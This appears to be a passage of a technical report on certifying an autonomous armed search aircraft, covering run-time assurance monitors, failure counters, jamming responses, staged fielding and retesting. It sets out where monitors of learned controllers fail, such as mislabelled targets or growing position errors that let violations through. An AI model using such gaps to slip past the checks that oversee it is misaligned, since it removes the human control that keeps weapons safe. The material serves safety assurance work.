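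A more autonomous system might also be certifiable if its memory is short enough. Suppose the search aircraft keeps no map and remembers only whether each of its last five searches succeeded. That memory has 2^5, or 32, possible states, and a run of 200 failures would leave it in the same state as a run of five. A team could simulate 300 searches from each state, or 9,600 searches, in about two hours on 100 machines at 100 times real speed. That would be enough to find a common fault in any of the 32 states, but not to prove that the breakdown rate is as low as 1 in 1,000.

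Such an aircraft would still need tests for errors that grow with running time and tests in unfamiliar surroundings. It would also lose its record of which valleys it had searched. That would rule it out for some missions, but for an armed aircraft that often has to operate under jamming, a less capable system that testers can examine thoroughly may be the better choice.

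## Limits, monitoring and retesting after fielding

A search aircraft that has completed thousands of failure runs may still have a fault that no test exposed. After fielding, engineers can limit the harm from such a fault, and the force that flies the aircraft can keep looking for it. Both depend on choosing the right limits and warning signs in advance.

### How run-time assurance works

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, then leveled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run-time assurance, the same kind of separate monitor that can protect a test flight. The main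 controller in this case was a person, but the arrangement also works when the main controller is software.

A common version, the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

- The main controller flies the mission, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The monitor tracks the aircraft's state and compares it with the limits.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.
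- The backup controller does something simple, such as turning away and circling.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex design to about 20 years earlier. Engineers certify the switching logic and the backup controller in advance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to recertify either one when the main controller changes, which would help with an aircraft that gets new software every two weeks.

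The backup has to take over while it can still prevent a violation. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but braking will no longer help. For a search aircraft flying straight at the edge of its area, the monitor must act at a distance of at least:

d = v² / (g tan φ) + vt + e

The first term is the radius of the turn, where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. The other terms allow for a delay of t seconds and a position error of e. At 60 meters per second, with a 30-degree bank, a two-second delay and a position error of 200 meters, d is 636 + 120 + 200, or 956 meters.

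Some systems filter commands instead of switching controllers, making the smallest change that keeps the aircraft within its limits. Others are latched, so the backup keeps control until a set condition is met, such as a person releasing it. Latching seems the better choice after a suspected breakdown. Without it, the backup would turn the aircraft away from the boundary and return control to software with the same corrupted map, which would probably steer toward the boundary again.

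In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes returning control to the main controller and retraining it after its mistake. This could make a robot safer, but on an armed aircraft, retraining in the field would change the controller, and the earlier tests would no longer cover it.

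### Evidence from the X-62A

The most relevant public flight tests used the X-62A, an American test aircraft modified from an F-16. In 2023, software trained with machine learning flew it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the software but never had to during the dogfights.

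This is encouraging but limited evidence. The program made 21 test flights. Even if all of them had included dogfights, zero interventions would be compatible with an intervention rate of up to 13% per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the program, so the flights did not all test the same system.

The aircraft has other protections besides the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) plans a hypothetical test in which run-time assurance would keep an aircraft flown by a learned controller from hitting another aircraft or leaving its area. The backup would be the X-62A's built-in safety trips, which switch off experimental software if it takes the aircraft outside a restricted range of flight conditions. Kohler does not report how often these trips activated during the dogfights.

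*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a more direct test of a safety filter on the same aircraft. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller and completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to exceed the limits. Because a person was flying, the result is evidence for the filter but not for any learned controller.

None of these tests involved a long run of mission failures. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A did not yet include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Those are the main reasons a search aircraft would keep failing.

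### Mistakes a monitor lets through

Run-time assurance can enforce a limit only if someone has specified it and the monitor can measure it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls defining a safety boundary with many variables, and checking it in real time, a significant challenge. For the search aircraft, late in a failure run, the results might be:

| What the aircraft does | Would the monitor stop it? |
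|---|---|
| Heads out of its assigned area | Yes, if its position is accurate |
| Attacks after its authorization has expired | Yes, if its clock is accurate |
| Attacks a weather radar inside its area | Only if the monitor can identify radars independently |
| Never returns to the valley where the radar is | No, because no rule forbids it |

The weather radar case is the most serious gap. If the monitor relies on the main software's label, "military radar", it will allow the attack. A second detector would help only if it did not make the same mistakes as the first.

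Limits can also cause mission failures. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes an experiment in which a drone stood in for a spacecraft inspecting another. The safety system kept the drone within its speed limits, but intervened so often that the drone never managed to inspect every point. This suggests that a monitor that kept turning the search aircraft away from a valley near the boundary could start a run of failures. The mission software might then mark the valley as empty, so the monitor should record each intervention as the reason the search failed.

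### How many failures to allow

A failure counter addresses the problem more directly by making the aircraft stop and wait for a human decision after k failed searches in a row. The team has to choose k based on its test results.

Suppose that testing under jamming has produced these estimates of the hazard, the chance of a breakdown at each failure:

- 1 in 100,000 for each of the first five failures
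- 1 in 10,000 for the sixth to tenth
- 1 in 1,000 for the eleventh to fourteenth
- 1 in 100 for the fifteenth to twentieth

A fleet expects to spend 10,000 hours under jamming, where each two-hour search has a 90% chance of failing. Each stop costs six hours, because the aircraft flies home and the crew clears its memory. If q is the chance that a search fails and hⱼ is the hazard at the j-th failure, the expected number of breakdowns in N searches is about:

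N × (qh₁ + q²h₂ + … + qᵏhₖ) / (1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹)

The results are:

| Failures allowed (k) | Radars found | Expected breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 277 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 349 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 431 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 459 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 480 | 6 |

A limit of three is too low, because it means finding 72 fewer radars than a limit of five while preventing almost no breakdowns. Raising the limit from 10 to 14 finds 28 more radars but adds about 0.6 breakdowns. A limit of five looks sensible for an armed aircraft, while 10 might be acceptable for one that only reports what it finds.

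In ordinary conditions, where 20% of searches fail, a limit of five consecutive failed searches would stop the aircraft about once in 3,900 searches. A limit of two would reduce its flying hours by 9%.

Establishing the low hazards in this example would take a great deal of testing. Even if 3,000 runs produced no breakdowns in the first five failures, the chance of a breakdown during those five could still be 1 in 1,000. With k = 5, the expected number of breakdowns across the fleet could then be up to about 0.8 instead of 0.03.

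The calculation also assumes that a successful search removes the accumulated risk, but one success may not repair a corrupted map. A second counter should record all failures since the crew last cleared the memory, to catch an aircraft that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds.

### When the radio is jammed too

A counter that asks for human instructions needs a working radio, and failures accumulate when the enemy is jamming. If half of the aircraft's searches were jammed, about 99.8% of its stops at five failures would happen under jamming. A radio link that works 95% of the time overall might work at only 30% of those stops. Designers therefore have to decide what the aircraft does when nobody answers:

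| Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Keep searching and attacking | It removes the safeguard when the risk is highest |
| Keep searching with weapons locked | The map may keep getting worse |
| Circle and wait | It uses fuel and makes the aircraft an easy target |
| Return to base | It ends the mission and needs reliable navigation |

For an armed aircraft, locking the weapons and returning home is probably the safest default, though an enemy who learned of it could force the aircraft home by jamming it for ten hours. Jamming satellite navigation may also make the return difficult, so engineers might not be able to prove in advance that the default is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that advance proof.

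Time-limited authority reduces dependence on radio. A commander could authorize attacks for ten hours, after which the weapons lock unless an operator renews the permission. The timer needs only an accurate clock, so the weapons would lock even if the radio link were lost. The timer should run separately from the mission software, and restarting the aircraft's computer should not renew the permission.

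### Clearing the memory

Crews can clear the memory on a schedule, after a set number of failures, or both. The interval should reflect how fast the damage builds up. In the earlier example, three jammed passes over a valley were enough to spoil the valley's entry in the map, so clearing the map after five failures could be too late. If the jamming continues, the new map will go wrong in the same way.

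Deleting only the entries made under jamming would keep the good information, but the software would have to label each entry with its time, sensor and source. Richard and colleagues note that developers of AI agents rarely record these details. They also warn that corrections take time to reach every copy of a shared memory, and that damage can accumulate in the meantime. If ten aircraft share a map, none should resume attacks until all ten have confirmed the correction.

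### Testing the monitor

A monitor can fail late in a run too. If a navigation error grows to 1,000 meters over 40 hours and the monitor allows for only 200, the aircraft could cross the boundary by 800 meters while the monitor still shows it inside. If the main software breaks down in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 breakdown in 100, then 1 run in 100,000 ends in an uncontrolled breakdown, provided the two failures are independent. If the same position error causes both, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

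Testers do not need to wait for the main software to misbehave. Like the pilot who attacked the X-62A's limits, a test program can order the search aircraft across its boundary in the first hour and again in the fortieth. The team should also:

- restart the computer after the fourth failure and check that the counter still reads four
- feed the monitor a slowly growing position error
- report a false find and check that the counter does not reset
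- cut the radio just before the aircraft asks for instructions

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose AI models. In their design, testing sets the monitor's thresholds. If those tests last only two hours each, the thresholds may be wrong for the thirtieth hour of a mission.

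False alarms also matter. Hobbs and colleagues report in their tutorial that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Operators could likewise turn off a monitor that made unnecessary interventions late in each failure run.

### Fielding in stages and reading the logs

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends certifying a system for limited tasks first and adding more as it matures, much as people earn qualifications during training. For the search aircraft, the stages might be:

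| Stage | What the aircraft may do | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search and report, unarmed | 3 |
| 2 | Search and report under jamming, unarmed | 10 |
| 3 | Attack, with an operator approving each target | 5 |
| 4 | Attack without approval, inside a small area | 5 |

Months of trouble-free service are a poor reason to move to the next stage. If ten aircraft each fly ten hours a day in ordinary conditions, the fleet will have a run of five failures about once every 78 days. Under jamming, the same flying hours would produce about seven such runs a day. Officials should therefore count failure runs rather than months or flying hours.

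Reviewers should read the logs of every run that reaches the limit, every intervention by the monitor, and a random sample of uneventful flights. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and replaying inputs from live missions to it. If the frozen copy rejects a weather radar that the fielded aircraft reported, the aircraft's retained state is a likely cause of the difference.

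### Retesting, expiry dates and who decides

The Department of Defense's operational test manual requires testing to continue after fielding, but somebody has to decide when a result calls for a new test. Richard and colleagues regard this as a main unsolved problem: nobody has established how much change in an agent's behavior should lead to retesting, a return to an earlier version, or withdrawal from service. A force can still set provisional triggers and name an owner for each. One possible arrangement, which goes further than the directive, is:

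| Trigger | Immediate response | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| A failure run exceeds the longest one tested | The aircraft returns and the crew saves its memory | The service's test organization |
| Replayed scenes show too much drift | The unit reloads the approved version | The program manager |
| The enemy uses a new kind of jammer | The unit lowers k | The service, with the operational test office |
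| The monitor misses a violation | All aircraft of that type stop attacking | The officials who approved fielding |
| The test evidence expires | The aircraft drops back one stage | The officials who approved fielding |

Software can change much faster than testers can respond. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the X-62A team learned to adapt its AI software quickly and upload it to the jet, sometimes in flight. An armed aircraft should return to an earlier stage after any update that affects the memory, and stay there until testers have repeated the relevant failure runs.

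Richard and colleagues also propose expiry conditions for uncertainty that tests cannot remove. The simplest condition is a date, but it could also be a change in the enemy's jamming or a set number of failure runs across the fleet. Suppose officials accepted a breakdown rate of 1 in 1,000 because they expected 100 failure runs. After 100 runs, the test results may still be valid, but the fleet has taken all the risk the officials accepted. Another 100 runs should require a new decision.

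### Commanders who loosen the limits

After repeated failures, a commander may have good reason to want to raise k, enlarge the search area, or lower the threshold for reporting a radar. In the earlier example, raising k from 5 to 14 would find 110 more radars, and each radar left in place might help the enemy shoot down a crewed aircraft. But the same change would also raise the expected number of breakdowns from 0.03 to 0.8.

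The Department of Defense's directive requires combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification and approval. The directive does not mention failure counters, but the most natural reading is that if testing and approval covered only five failures in a row, allowing 14 would exceed what officials approved, even if the aircraft's software had not changed. The directive's waiver for urgent military needs does not mention the commander's duty or the testing requirements.

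Operators can also loosen a limit one decision at a time. If the aircraft stops after every five failures and an operator tells it to continue 80% of the time, about half of the runs that would reach 20 failures without the stops will still reach 20. An order to continue should not reset the failure count, and the aircraft should reject such orders once the count reaches the longest run of failures that testers have covered.

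Commanders still need some flexibility. Auto GCAS has a normal mode, a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, and an off switch, which Hobbs and colleagues credit with helping pilots trust it. Officials could approve two limits for the search aircraft, five failures by default and ten when a named commander accepts the added risk in writing. Testers would have to test both limits before fielding, because a commander who has just lost several aircraft to a radar that still hasn't been found is unlikely to wait for 3,000 more runs.
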